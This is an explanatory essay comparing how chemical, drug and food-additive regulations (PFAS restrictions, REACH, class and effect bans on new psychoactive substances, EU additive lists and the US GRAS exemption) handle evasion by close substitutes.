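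The case for exempting some PFAS is strongest for fluoropolymers such as PTFE. ECHA's risk committee acknowledged that there is limited evidence that they are toxic, spread through the environment or build up in living things. It still wanted them covered, because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS. News.at's *Anhaltende Diskussion um Umgang mit PFAS in der EU* recounts a lobbying claim that the OECD had rated fluoropolymers of low concern. The OECD denied this, saying it had never assessed them.

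Requiring proof for each compound would restore the five-year procedure that made the class ban attractive. The chemist Martin Scheringer, also quoted by News.at, says testing each PFAS separately is not feasible. The demand is also somewhat circular, because nobody has had to produce the evidence for most PFAS.

### Why registration is not approval

The reason lies in REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals. A firm that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it by filing information about its properties. The firm may then sell the substance without any authority first agreeing that it is safe. Officials can later place it on a candidate list of substances of very high concern, and then on an authorisation list, which sets a date after which each use needs permission. They can also restrict it directly, as they did with BPA in thermal paper.

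The motto of REACH is "no data, no market", but Boursorama's *PFAS : le bouclier réglementaire de l'UE présente "de nombreuses failles"* (2026) explains that most PFAS escape registration because firms make or import less than a tonne a year, or because they are polymers, which are exempt. Even registered substances often lack basic hazard data. In 2023 ECHA had yet to reach a final view on almost 90% of them.

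Pesticides and biocides (products such as disinfectants, wood preservatives and rat poisons) are subject to an allowlist instead. They may contain only active substances that the EU has approved, and each finished product needs its own authorisation. A pesticide's authorisation covers a particular crop and pest. At the end of 2022 the EU had approved 454 active substances for pesticides and 280 for biocides, while REACH had 15,544 full, active registrations. Among industrial chemicals, 165 entries were only on the candidate list and 59 were on the authorisation list, with some entries covering whole groups.

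### Which regime replaced more?

All three regimes also try to move firms away from hazardous substances already in use, so they are at least roughly comparable.

Officials flag the more hazardous approved substances in pesticides and biocides as candidates for substitution. When a product contains one, national authorities must look for a safer alternative and can refuse the product if they find one, but they almost never find one. A 2018 Commission study covered 278 such comparisons for pesticides, and none had identified a workable safer alternative. Of 1,394 comparisons for biocides between 2013 and 2019, 92% found none.

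The share of approved substances that were flagged fell, mainly because companies didn't apply to renew old approvals. It went from 16% in 2015 to 12% in 2022 for pesticides, and from 26% in 2014 to 14% in 2022 for biocides.

The figures for REACH look better. ECHA estimated that use of the substances on its authorisation list fell by 45%, or 600,000 tonnes, between 2010 and 2021. A smaller analysis of Swedish data is more informative because it compares these substances with other substances of very high concern that didn't need authorisation. Companies cut their use of the listed substances by about 40% relative to the others.

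These figures don't show that the denylist works better. The REACH figures are in tonnes, while those for pesticides and biocides count substances, and the EU publishes no volumes that would allow a direct comparison. Much of an approval system's effect also comes from keeping substances off the market in the first place, so they never need replacing. And a fall in tonnage doesn't show what firms used instead, which is largely unknown for REACH.

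Researchers have studied what replaced trichloroethylene, a metal-cleaning solvent that causes cancer. After it went on the REACH lists, its use in the EU fell by about 95%, from 53,000 tonnes in 2010 to 2,650 in 2022. Most companies switched to perchloroethylene, the closest substitute that worked in their existing process, although water-based cleaning and alcohols were also available. Perchloroethylene has similar hazards, but the EU classifies it only as a suspected carcinogen, so it isn't on the candidate list.

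The allowlist has also admitted close relatives. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that block signals in insects' nerves, and the EU withdrew most of them from farming because they harm bees. It had also approved sulfoxaflor and flupyradifurone, which have different structures but act on the same receptor. A systematic review found that both harm beneficial insects at realistic doses, and in 2022 the Commission restricted sulfoxaflor to permanent greenhouses. Flupyradifurone remains approved, and the EU's food safety authority saw no reason to reconsider that, though it asked for more work on solitary bees. The approval process required safety data before sale, but regulators judged the relatives acceptable, which may have allowed another regrettable substitution.

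Substitution was slow under each system for a different reason. Under the pesticide allowlist, a replacement has to work against the same pest at a competitive price, and it needs its own approval, so the list delays safer new pesticides as well as dangerous ones. Authorities also like to keep three or four types of pesticide available for each pest, in case it becomes resistant to one. Partly for that reason, the EU has kept renewing its approval of blood-thinning rat poisons that fail several of its own standard requirements.

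Under REACH, the company that wants to keep using a listed chemical writes the analysis of alternatives. It normally gets permission only if there is no suitable alternative, so it has little reason to look hard for one. Others may comment, but often no manufacturer stands to gain from promoting a method such as washing metal with water.

### Evasion or ordinary business?

A paper maker that switches from BPA to BPS has done what the law required and isn't necessarily evading it. It wants to make readable receipts cheaply, which nobody objects to, and BPS's effect on hormones is a side effect it has no use for. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, was selling the same cooling sensation that California was trying to remove from cigarettes.

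Some conduct is harder to excuse, such as marketing BPS paper as "BPA-free" once there was good reason to suspect that BPS was also harmful. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a firm knew or didn't ask, and the denylist fails the same way in both cases.

Which remedy will work depends on why a firm turns to a close relative of a banned chemical. A firm that only needs a working developer will take a safer one if the price is acceptable, so better information or a fee on hazardous chemicals could change what it buys. Taxes on hazardous pesticides have moved farmers towards less risky products. These measures won't work as well on a seller whose customers want the banned effect itself, as with many of the drugs that governments ban by class.

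Some replacements are probably safer. Non-bisphenol developers became more common in US receipts between 2017 and 2022, and ECHA expected developers other than BPA and BPS to reach 39% of the EU market. Each still needs to be checked individually, because even phenol-free developers can be harmful. Pergafast 201 is toxic to aquatic life and a potential endocrine disruptor, and another phenol-free option hardly breaks down in the environment.

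The best substitute for a banned chemical may not be another chemical. A study of 2,968 uses of neonicotinoids found a chemical alternative in 98% of cases and at least one non-chemical method in 78%. Shops can also use less chemically coated receipt paper by asking customers whether they want a receipt.

It is also unclear how common regrettable substitution is. Researchers study the replacements that went wrong, because a switch to something harmless gives them little to write about. The well-known cases show that banned chemicals often return as close relatives, but not what share of the 600,000 tonnes followed this pattern.

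## Can drug laws get ahead of newly designed drugs?

Unlike a paper mill replacing BPA, someone who sells substitutes for cannabis or heroin needs to reproduce the banned effect. These sellers offer new psychoactive substances, which imitate the effects of controlled drugs. Chemists often design them to fall outside existing laws.

According to the European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026*, European countries reported 50 newly designed drugs for the first time in 2025, about one a week, and the agency was monitoring 1,050 by the end of that year. Many come and go quickly, and only about 400 of the substances already known turned up on the market in 2024.

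Legislators have found five main ways to decide whether a law covers a molecule that nobody has seen before:

| Design | Test for a new molecule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named substances | Is its name on the list? | UN drug conventions |
| Chemical class | Does its structure fit a written definition? | Germany (2016), China (2019 and 2021) |
| Analogue | Is it "substantially similar" to a listed drug? | United States (1986) |
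| Effect | Does it act on the mind, and is it not exempt? | United Kingdom (2016) |
| Approval | Has its maker shown that the risk is low? | New Zealand (2013) |

Each design in the table deals with a weakness of the one above it, though countries didn't adopt them in this order and many use more than one.

### One name at a time

The UN drug conventions list substances by name, and a UN commission adds to the lists each year on the advice of the World Health Organization's experts. A ban on a named substance is easy to enforce, because a laboratory only has to compare a sample with a reference. But sellers can also use the lists to find out which substances are still legal.

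HHC, a chemically altered relative of the compounds in cannabis, first appeared in Europe in 2022. Shops sold it as a legal alternative to cannabis, and it came under international control only in December 2025. By then the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA) had counted 40 such "semi-synthetic" cannabinoids, and sellers now offer several of them as replacements for HHC.

Governments can speed up the process of banning new drugs by name. Since November 2011, British ministers have been able to ban a substance for 12 months while their advisers study its harms. But somebody still has to find the substance and identify it first.

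### Defining a family

Class bans on drugs define a family by its chemical structure, as the PFAS proposal does. The UK adopted one in 1977 for a family of stimulants that includes ecstasy. This made another member, PMMA, illegal in Britain decades before the UN listed it in 2016. But the ban alone didn't keep PMMA out of the country. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) reports that the drug was found 11 times in post-mortem tests from Britain.

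Producers can also look for drugs that fall just outside a legal definition. One example is synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same sites in the brain as cannabis. Chemists think of these molecules as four connected parts: a head, a linker, a core and a tail. Germany and China each wrote this four-part structure into law, according to Pasin, Nedahl and colleagues (2022) in *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material*.

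Germany's 2016 act, amended in 2019, lists features that chemists had already seen in each part of a molecule. A molecule that combines these features is illegal, even if it is new. Producers responded with tails that the law didn't list, such as those with cyclobutylmethyl, norbornylmethyl and tosyl groups. The German definition is in effect a denylist of parts, so like other denylists, it doesn't cover what isn't listed.

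China's ban, which took effect in July 2021, covers any molecule with one of seven cores joined to the rest in a specified way, whatever its head and tail. Changing the tail no longer avoids the ban, so producers changed the join instead. AD-18, a compound Chinese chemists reported that same year, differs from a banned one by a single small link between the core and the linker. An older drug, MDA-19, also came back, along with new relatives, because its core and linker don't fit the definition.

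On 1 February 2022, seven months after the ban began, Danish customs officers at Copenhagen Airport seized 25.7 grams of beige powder. It was a second compound with the same altered join as AD-18. Pasin and colleagues compared it with a database of 5,476 compounds and found no good match, so they had to work out the structure from scratch. A molecule that falls outside the legal definition can therefore also go unidentified in the laboratory for a while.

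The Chinese definition does seem to have forced evaders to accept a less effective drug. In laboratory tests, AD-18 was considerably weaker than its banned relative and had a smaller maximum effect. A larger dose can make up for the lower potency but not for the smaller maximum effect. This is the result to hope for from a rule that covers the working part of a molecule, but it comes from a single compound.

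### "Substantially similar"

The United States tried to cover new drugs without defining them chemically. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 lets prosecutors treat a substance as a controlled drug if its structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in the two strictest legal categories. They generally also have to show that it has a similar or stronger effect, or that the seller presented it that way. Congress didn't define "substantially similar", so a producer can't tell from the law exactly which substances it covers.

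That leaves courts to decide whether a new drug is similar enough to a banned one. Chemists have no agreed measure of similarity, and expert witnesses often contradict each other. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado held that the Federal Analogue Act was too vague to apply to a drug called AET, because experts disagreed about whether it qualified as an analogue. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant either knew the law controlled the substance or knew the features that made it an analogue.

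The act also applies only to substances meant for human consumption, so sellers printed "not for human consumption" on packets of stimulants and called them bath salts. A jury can disbelieve the label, but prosecutors still have to prove that the seller intended people to consume the product.

A vague rule may deter a cautious firm more than a clear rule would, because the firm can't tell how similar its product can safely be to a banned drug. But an anonymous producer overseas has much less to fear from an American jury. A conviction also settles only one case, so the next defendant can dispute whether the law covers the same molecule. Perhaps for these reasons, American authorities have also kept adding individual drugs and classes of drugs to their lists.

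### From fentanyls to nitazenes

Fentanyl is a painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine, and chemists can alter it in many ways without losing the effect. China, long the main source of the illegal supply to the United States, at first banned variants by name. It added six to its list in 2015, four in 2017 and two in 2018, according to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl* (Wang, Lassi and colleagues, 2022). In May 2019, China banned the whole class. The United States had issued its own class ban, initially temporary, in February 2018.

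Fentanyl variants then became much less common in Europe. The EUDA reports that nitazenes, another family of opioids, have largely replaced them since 2019. A Swiss company first made nitazenes in the 1950s as possible painkillers, but no country ever approved them. They act on the same brain receptor as fentanyl but have a different chemical skeleton, so a definition based on fentanyl doesn't cover them. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (Scully, Castle and colleagues, 2026) links the class bans to the rise of opioids unrelated to fentanyl and cites an estimate that the strongest nitazene is about 40 times as potent as fentanyl.

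Authorities at first controlled nitazenes by name, and, as with earlier drugs, new variants replaced the controlled ones. Isotonitazene appeared in 2019 and caused dozens of poisonings and deaths. Its use fell sharply after the United States listed it in August 2020, but deaths and poisonings from metonitazene began that November. Seven more nitazenes followed in 2021 and 2022. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* (Barra, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN had put ten nitazenes under international control by 2025. The new compound named in the title lacks the nitro group that gives the family its name.

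China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Early evidence suggests the ban may substantially reduce supply to Europe, but the EUDA has already identified a likely successor, the orphines. Eleven European countries have found one orphine, cychlorphine. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths of people who had taken orphines. The EUDA (2026) said only that the Chinese ban "may redirect the market" in a news release.

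That caution is justified, because in both cases the successor was on sale before the Chinese ban that supposedly produced it. Laboratories detected isotonitazene in Canada in March 2019 and in Estonia in April, and China's fentanyl ban took effect in May. European authorities seized 5.6 kilograms of material containing an orphine in 2024, a year before China's nitazene ban. Producers may have been anticipating the Chinese bans or responding to the American one. It seems at least as likely that they are always trying new families of drugs, and that a class ban helps determine which one takes over.

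Producers can also respond to tighter laws by making the same drug in another country. Wang and colleagues report that traffickers expanded fentanyl production in India after China tightened its rules. The EUDA sees signs that production of synthetic cannabinoids has moved to Europe since China's ban. In 2024 Dutch authorities seized 107 kilograms of powder and 130 litres of liquid containing MDMB-4en-PINACA, one of the main compounds that the ban had made scarce.

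### Banning the effect

The UK tried to end this contest with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force on 26 May 2016. It bans the production, import and supply of anything that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Medicines, alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and food are exempt, as are drugs that the Misuse of Drugs Act already controls. The British rule for psychoactive substances is therefore default deny with a short allowlist. Because the ban depends on a drug's effect rather than its chemical structure, changing the molecule can't make it legal if it is still psychoactive.

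The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 removes the wait for a new drug to be listed, but some delay remains while laboratories test it. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) explains that a laboratory must match a suspected drug to a reference sample, and that prosecutors need test results showing that the drug is psychoactive. Defendants have disputed this evidence for nitrous oxide and synthetic cannabinoids, and have also argued that nitrous oxide is an exempt medicine, but the courts ruled against them. Cases involving a compound that nobody has tested are still hard to prosecute. Rock and colleagues treat one cannabinoid found in a death in 2022 as outside the act because nobody had yet shown that it was psychoactive.

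The act's clearest success was in reducing sales in shops. Within six months, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold new psychoactive substances, and 31 "head shops", which had sold them openly, had closed. The act wasn't responsible for all of this. A police operation in Scotland had almost ended the retail trade there before the law took effect, and officials in Northern Ireland had used consumer-protection rules to do the same.

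Use of new psychoactive substances also fell. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken one in the past year dropped from 0.7% in 2015/16 to 0.4% in 2016/17, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. Overall drug use didn't change significantly. Almost all of the fall was among people who also took other illegal drugs, so it probably reflected price and availability more than respect for the law. The survey covers households, so it misses most homeless people and prisoners. In prisons, use of synthetic cannabinoids stayed high or rose.

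Much of the remaining trade left places that officials could easily watch. The share of users who had last bought from a shop fell from 25% to 13%, while the share who had last bought from a stranger rose from 2% to 8%. In Manchester, researchers heard that street dealers had appeared almost at once, often close to the former head shops. Of 104 British websites thought to sell these drugs, 17 announced they had moved to other EU countries. Nitrous oxide, which the act also covers, was about as popular afterwards as in 2013/14.

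New substances kept appearing as well. A Home Office testing programme found eight that were new to the UK in 2016/17, the same number as the year before and twice the number in each of the two years before that. These numbers are too small to show a trend. In Wales, a service that tests drug samples found 73 different new psychoactive substances in a year after the act, down from 128 in a year before it.

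The review's summary offers two explanations for the continued arrival of new drugs. One is that producers still gain by evading the older Misuse of Drugs Act, because selling a drug it doesn't list is still illegal but carries lighter penalties. In 2017 the average prison sentence for supply offences under the older act ranged from 15 months for the least serious class of drug to 45 months for the most serious. Under the new act it was eight months for supply and ten for possession with intent to supply. The other explanation is that producers design drugs for a world market, and many other countries still use lists of names. A later chapter adds that some customers may want to try something new.

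The world-market explanation seems stronger to me than the sentencing one, since British dealers import these drugs and

 rarely design them.

The two British laws have also conflicted. In December 2016 the government's advisers recommended temporary bans under the older law on the opioid U-47,700 and several tranquillisers. The minister refused because temporary bans would have made it legal to possess these drugs in prison, which only the new act forbade. Permanent bans followed in June 2017.

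The Home Office warns that its review can't prove that the act caused any of these changes. The ban began everywhere in the UK at once, so there was no region to compare against, and nobody knows which substances the government would otherwise have banned by name. Some drugs also moved to the older law during the period, including a large family of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016. Humphries (2022) reviewed later developments and saw a gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

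### Fifteen years of British deaths

Rock and colleagues compared British, Chinese and UN drug controls using the drugs detected in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. More than 85% of coroners there voluntarily report such deaths to a national programme. For each opioid, stimulant and cannabinoid, the researchers noted when each authority had controlled it and whether detections then fell. They ran no statistical tests because the controls came too close together to separate their effects.

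Britain usually controlled a drug before China did, but detections tended to fall after the Chinese controls. For example, the UK banned the stimulant mephedrone in April 2010. Laboratories found it 46 times in deaths that year and still found it 34 times in 2015. China banned it in October 2015, and detections fell to seven in 2016. The Psychoactive Substances Act also took effect in 2016, but it can't easily explain this fall, since mephedrone had already been illegal in Britain for six years.

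The UN's role is harder to isolate, because both countries have to adopt its listings. Chinese controls didn't always work. Four fentanyl variants that China banned in 2015 turned up 18 times in 2017, perhaps because enforcement was weak at first or dealers still had stock.

The study's figures for synthetic cannabinoids allow a rough comparison of naming with class control. This table groups the detections by the year in which China controlled each compound:

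| Controlled in China | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 18 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 41 | 54 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 (year of the class ban) | 1 | 5 | 50 | 81 | 100 | 10 |
| Not controlled, or unidentified | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

In 2018, China controlled two more of the compounds in this table by name. Within a year, detections of those two fell from 54 to five, while detections of compounds that China hadn't yet controlled rose from five to 50. By 2020, total detections were higher than before. But after China banned the whole class in 2021, total detections fell from 112 to 14, and other compounds didn't replace the banned ones in 2022.

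Late reports from coroners can't explain much of that fall, since detections of ordinary cannabis were almost identical in the two years, at 511 and 512. A more serious concern is that replacement drugs went undetected, because coroners don't always order tests for new drugs and laboratories can fail to recognise them, as the Danish seizure shows. The figures also stop in 2022, before the large Dutch seizures of a compound that the ban had covered. The class ban probably caused a steep fall, but how long it lasted is less clear.

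From May 2016, the British act made it illegal to supply nearly all the compounds in the table, including those nobody had yet named, but detections still peaked in 2021. China's definition was narrower than Britain's, but it applied where the factories were. The British act applied mainly to shops, dealers and parcels, and many small parcels got through. For these drugs, where a country could enforce its rule seems to have mattered more than how broad the rule was.

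New drugs made up only 1.0% of opioid detections between 2013 and 2022, and 6.0% of stimulant detections over the whole study. Rock and colleagues suggest that the British act pushed some users back to cocaine, which laboratories found 1,779 times in 2022. It may have, but cocaine detections had already risen from 264 in 2012 to 502 in 2015, before the act began. The Home Office found too little evidence to say whether the general population had switched to other drugs.

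The evidence for a shift among opioids is stronger but not conclusive. Fentanyl variants had nearly disappeared from the study by 2022, when laboratories detected nitazenes 18 times. Barra and colleagues report that nitazenes were involved in 179 deaths in the UK in 2024.

### Fewer new molecules, more tonnes

If class bans make evasion harder, fewer new molecules should appear. European countries reported 101 new psychoactive substances for the first time in 2014, 51 in 2017, 46 in 2020 and 50 in 2025. The EUDA attributes the decline partly to controls in Europe and in producer countries, particularly for fentanyl variants and synthetic cannabinoids.

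The timing supports only part of this. The total had halved by 2017, before China's class bans of 2019 and 2021. That fall followed China's ban on 116 named substances in October 2015 and the broad British and German laws of 2016. The later class bans may have changed which drug families producers explored without much effect on the total. Cannabinoids still accounted for 27 of the 50 new substances in 2025, and 16 of those 27 were semi-synthetic, like HHC.

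The quantity of new psychoactive substances reported by EU countries has meanwhile grown, reaching a record 55 tonnes in 2024, the fifth record in a row. Five substances made up almost 90% of it. Two of them, the stimulants 2-MMC and NEP, came under EU-wide control only in January 2026. A producer who can ship tonnes of a drug that is already on the market has little reason to invent another, so a low count of new molecules doesn't mean that the law is working.

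### What should the rule match?

How a drug law defines what it bans also determines who has to do the difficult work. If the law lists drugs by name, officials must investigate substances one after another. If it bans a chemical class, the chemists who draft the definition must guess what producers might change. Under a "substantially similar" standard, a jury must decide whether a new drug is similar enough to a banned one. If the law bans drugs by their effect, someone must demonstrate that effect in a laboratory.

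A broader rule also bans more things that nobody meant to ban. When the UK widened its definition of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016, it had to leave out several compounds with medical uses. China lets officials reclassify a fentanyl variant if doctors find a use for it. The British effect ban would cover coffee and beer without its exemptions. These exemptions have worked well so far. The Home Office found no sign of damage to exempt trades and hadn't needed to change the list by 2018. But they protect familiar products, so a newly invented, safer intoxicant would be illegal from the start.

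None of these rules is based directly on how harmful a drug is. If a mild drug and a deadly one are equally illegal, a seller has no legal reason to prefer the mild one, and a more potent drug is easier to smuggle because a smaller parcel holds as many doses. Rock and colleagues point to methoxetamine, a stronger and longer-lasting drug than ketamine, which sellers offered as a legal replacement after Britain controlled ketamine. Nitazenes fit the same pattern, though a few such cases don't prove that bans generally make drugs more dangerous.

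### New Zealand's empty list

New Zealand tried to regulate new drugs by how harmful they were. Its Psychoactive Substances Act, which took effect in July 2013, banned the sale of any psychoactive product without approval. To get approval, a maker had to pay for tests and show that the product posed no more than a low risk of harm.

While officials set up the full system, they gave interim approval to a few dozen products that were already on sale and had not caused obvious trouble. They also licensed the shops, whose number fell from several thousand to fewer than 200. Customers were now concentrated around fewer shops, and residents complained about addiction and disorder. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred regulators from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe. This made approval extremely difficult, because researchers normally test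 new drugs on animals before testing them on people.

The law is still in force, but no product is known to have received full approval, so there was no test of the scheme's most interesting idea, that makers would stop inventing ways around the law if they could sell a drug legally after proving it was fairly safe. For buyers, an empty allowlist is the same as a complete ban, and dealers kept selling synthetic cannabinoids illegally. New Zealand's coroner linked these drugs to dozens of deaths in 2017 and 2018.

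## Do lists of approved food additives prevent evasion?

New Zealand's empty list is weak evidence of how an allowlist works in daily use. Lists of approved food additives are a better test, because they have hundreds of entries and manufacturers rely on them. Additives are substances such as colours, sweeteners and preservatives that firms put into food for a technical purpose. The EU permits more than 300 of them and prohibits the rest. Firms therefore gain little by reformulating, and those that want to avoid the list have looked for other ways to do so.

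### How an additive gets onto the EU list

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires that an additive be safe, that it meet a technological need, and that its use benefit consumers without misleading them. A dye that made old meat look fresh could therefore fail even if it were harmless.

A manufacturer usually starts by applying to the European Commission, which asks the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for an opinion. EFSA's scientists look at how the body absorbs the substance, whether it damages DNA, and how it affects animals that eat it for long periods. If the data allow, they set an acceptable daily intake, often a hundredth of the highest dose that did not harm the animals, and estimate whether people would exceed it. The Commission then drafts an entry for the list, and the member states vote on it.

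Each entry covers specific uses of a substance. In November 2011 the EU approved steviol glycosides, sweeteners from the stevia plant, but only in certain foods, according to the University of Reading's record of changes to the law. Most of those foods have their own maximum dose. Where an entry sets no maximum, a firm may use only as much as the purpose requires.

An approval can also stop covering an additive if the manufacturer changes the production method. A firm that switches from extracting a substance from a plant to producing it with microbes, or that shrinks its particles, may have to submit it for a new evaluation. The EU's additive list thus avoids much of the trouble with broad entries, because permission to use a sweetener in soft drinks doesn't cover its use in bread or an untested new version of the sweetener.

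### Removing titanium dioxide

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment that manufacturers used for decades in sweets, chewing gum and icing. In 2016 EFSA reviewed it and found no sign that it damaged DNA, but asked for more data. In 2021, after reviewing new studies of the pigment's smallest particles, EFSA concluded that it could no longer rule out such damage and so could not set a safe daily intake. The Commission removed titanium dioxide from the list in January 2022 and gave manufacturers until August to stop using it.

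EFSA had not shown that the pigment harmed anyone, and it didn't have to, because an additive needs continuing evidence of safety to stay on an allowlist. The evidence was open to argument. Great Britain's advisers were less worried by it, and Great Britain did not adopt the ban.

Some confectioners replaced titanium dioxide with rice starch, which also whitens a coating. Ordinary starch counts as a food in EU law, so it needed no approval as an additive. This was probably a good outcome, but other firms could use the same route for a less safe replacement.

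### Curing ham with vegetables

Meat producers add nitrite to ham and bacon because it keeps the meat pink and stops the bacterium that causes botulism. Nitrite can form compounds that cause cancer, so the EU limits how much producers may add. It appears on labels as an additive with an E number, which puts some shoppers off.

Celery and spinach are rich in nitrate, which certain bacteria turn into nitrite. A producer can therefore cure meat by adding a concentrated vegetable extract and a bacterial culture instead of adding nitrite directly. The label then lists a vegetable extract, which sounds like an ingredient rather than an additive. The change is almost entirely in the labelling, since the nitrite does the same job and carries the same risk.

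A committee of experts from the member states replied in 2018 that such an extract counts as a food additive when it is added to preserve meat, whatever plant it came from. The extracts don't match the approved forms of nitrite and nitrate, so the allowlist blocks them. American labelling rules, by contrast, for years classed meat cured with celery powder as "uncured" and let producers label it as having no added nitrite except what occurs naturally in the celery.

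### When is a colour a food?

Colours are harder to classify because people have long coloured food with other food. The EU regulation exempts saffron, for instance, even when a cook uses it for its colour. But it treats a pigment as an additive if the manufacturer obtained it by "selective extraction", which means pulling out the pigment and leaving most of the nutrients and flavour behind.

Colouring foods fall between saffron and purified pigments. They are concentrates made from foods such as carrots, beetroot and spirulina. EXBERRY, a brand that sells them, says that manufacturers typically use them mainly for colour and that the EU doesn't class them as additives. So a drinks maker can colour a product with carrot concentrate without listing an E number for it.

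The Commission began work on guidance in 2007, according to FoodBev Media, and the member states' committee endorsed it on 29 November 2013. The source has to be a food that people normally eat in the EU, and FoodNavigator's *When is a colour not a colour?* adds that processing should be minimal. According to the Dutch food regulator NVWA, the main test is an "enrichment factor", which compares the ratio of pigment to other constituents in the extract with the same ratio in the original plant. If a juice has 1 gram of pigment for every 100 grams of nutrients, boiling off water doesn't change that ratio, so the factor is 1. If a solvent instead produces an extract with 1 gram of pigment for every 10 grams of nutrients, the factor is 10, and the extract looks much more like an additive.

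This test is sensible because it relies on a laboratory measurement rather than the manufacturer's stated intent. But it also gives manufacturers a number to stay under, so a firm can adjust its process until the concentrate just qualifies, as parents in the school example buy just enough books.

The guidance also has a weak legal footing. By June 2019 the Commission had taken it off its website for review. NATCOL, a trade association for natural colours, told its members in *Legal review of the EU Guidance Notes on coloring Foods* (2019) that the underlying regulation was unchanged and that the industry was still following the notes. There is a similar boundary between flavour enhancers, which are additives, and flavourings, which are covered by a separate law. The European Commission tried to settle that boundary in *Guidance notes on the classification of a flavouring substance with modifying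 properties* (2014), which also has no formal legal force.

### Why firms argue about the definition

An allowlist blocks unlisted items by default only if they fall within its scope. A list of approved additives doesn't cover ingredients outside the definition of an additive, so a firm with a doubtful ingredient has more reason to argue that it is not an additive than to contest EFSA's toxicology.

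A firm can argue in several ways that a substance is not a food additive under EU law. The EU defines an additive as a substance that people don't normally eat as food and that firms add for a technological purpose, so a firm can say that people do normally eat the substance, or that it added the substance for flavour or nutrition. It can also say that the substance is a processing aid, which acts during manufacture and has no technical effect in the finished food. The regulation also exempts particular substances, including edible gelatin, inulin and several kinds of treated starch.

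Firms whose ingredients fall outside the definition of an additive must still follow other EU rules. These ban unsafe food and require approval for novel foods, meaning those that Europeans didn't eat to any significant degree before May 1997. At least one of these rules would usually stop or delay a new molecule, but a concentrated version of a familiar vegetable may avoid both. The EU's lists have therefore pushed firms that evade them towards familiar materials. This seems better than the trade in untested drugs, though familiar materials can still contain a good deal of nitrite.

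### The American exemption

The United States also requires approval for food additives before sale, under a 1958 law. The law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS) under the conditions of their intended use. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) explains that people originally took the exemption to cover common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, which nobody wanted to send through an approval process.

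The law doesn't require the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide whether a substance is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). A company may gather the evidence, consult experts whom it chooses and pays, conclude that its substance is GRAS, and start selling it without telling the FDA. If the FDA later disagrees, the substance becomes an unapproved additive and its sale is illegal. The formal default is still to deny, but the company that wants to sell the substance can decide for itself whether the substance needs approval.

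For a time the FDA reviewed petitions to affirm that a substance was GRAS. Mondaq's *Generally Recognized As Safe* (2026) says these reviews took up considerable resources. In 1997 the FDA proposed a lighter procedure in which companies could notify it voluntarily.

Companies had filed 1,309 notices by March 2025, according to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule it proposed in August 2026. Of these, 94 were still pending. The FDA had no questions about 961 of the others, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and found an insufficient basis for the company's conclusion in only 23.

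Withdrawals outnumbered refusals by ten to one. Some were probably harmless, since a company may withdraw a notice to add data and file again. But a company that expects a refusal can also withdraw to avoid a refusal letter, then keep selling the substance on its own authority. The FDA cites products that stay on the market after a withdrawal as one reason it wants new rules.

### How many substances came in without notice?

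Nobody knows how many substances have entered food through the exemption, because it doesn't require anyone to keep count. A 2011 study estimated that about 1,000 substances were in human food based on a company's own unreported conclusion that they were safe. The estimate draws on interviews with the food industry and on public notices and reports. It excludes ingredients in common use before 1958 and flavours that an industry panel had reviewed.

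In its analysis, the FDA takes that figure as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint of 2,000. It assumed the higher numbers to calculate costs and asked the public for better ones. If 2,000 is right, companies have notified the FDA of only about 40% of the combined total.

Flavours are a separate group, reviewed by a panel run by a trade body, the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association. The FDA counts 1,740 substances that entered food through the panel's conclusions without being covered by a federal regulation. These are less hidden than the others because the association publishes its lists. But its members make and sell flavours, so the panel isn't independent in the way EFSA is.

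Many of the unreported substances may be safe, but the FDA may learn of an unsafe one only after people fall ill. In 2022 hundreds of Americans reported illness after eating a lentil dish that contained tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. Two years later the FDA announced that tara flour was an unapproved additive, although it had not proved that the flour caused the illnesses.

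### Industry's defence and the reform of 2026

The industry's best argument is that the exemption changes who decides but not the standard of evidence. According to Mondaq's *US Food And Drug Administration Publishes Proposed Rule On Substances Generally Recognized* (2026), a GRAS conclusion for a substance that wasn't widely used in food before 1958 already requires evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive approval. The necessary safety data must also be public. In Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026), Jeff Ventura of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade group, defends the exemption as a practical and predictable way to bring new ingredients to market. The council would accept a registry of GRAS ingredients if companies could still reach their own GRAS conclusions.

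A standard is weaker, though, when nobody outside the company checks whether it is met. Even when companies chose to submit their reasoning, about a fifth of completed notices ended in withdrawal or refusal. There is no comparable figure for companies that submitted nothing.

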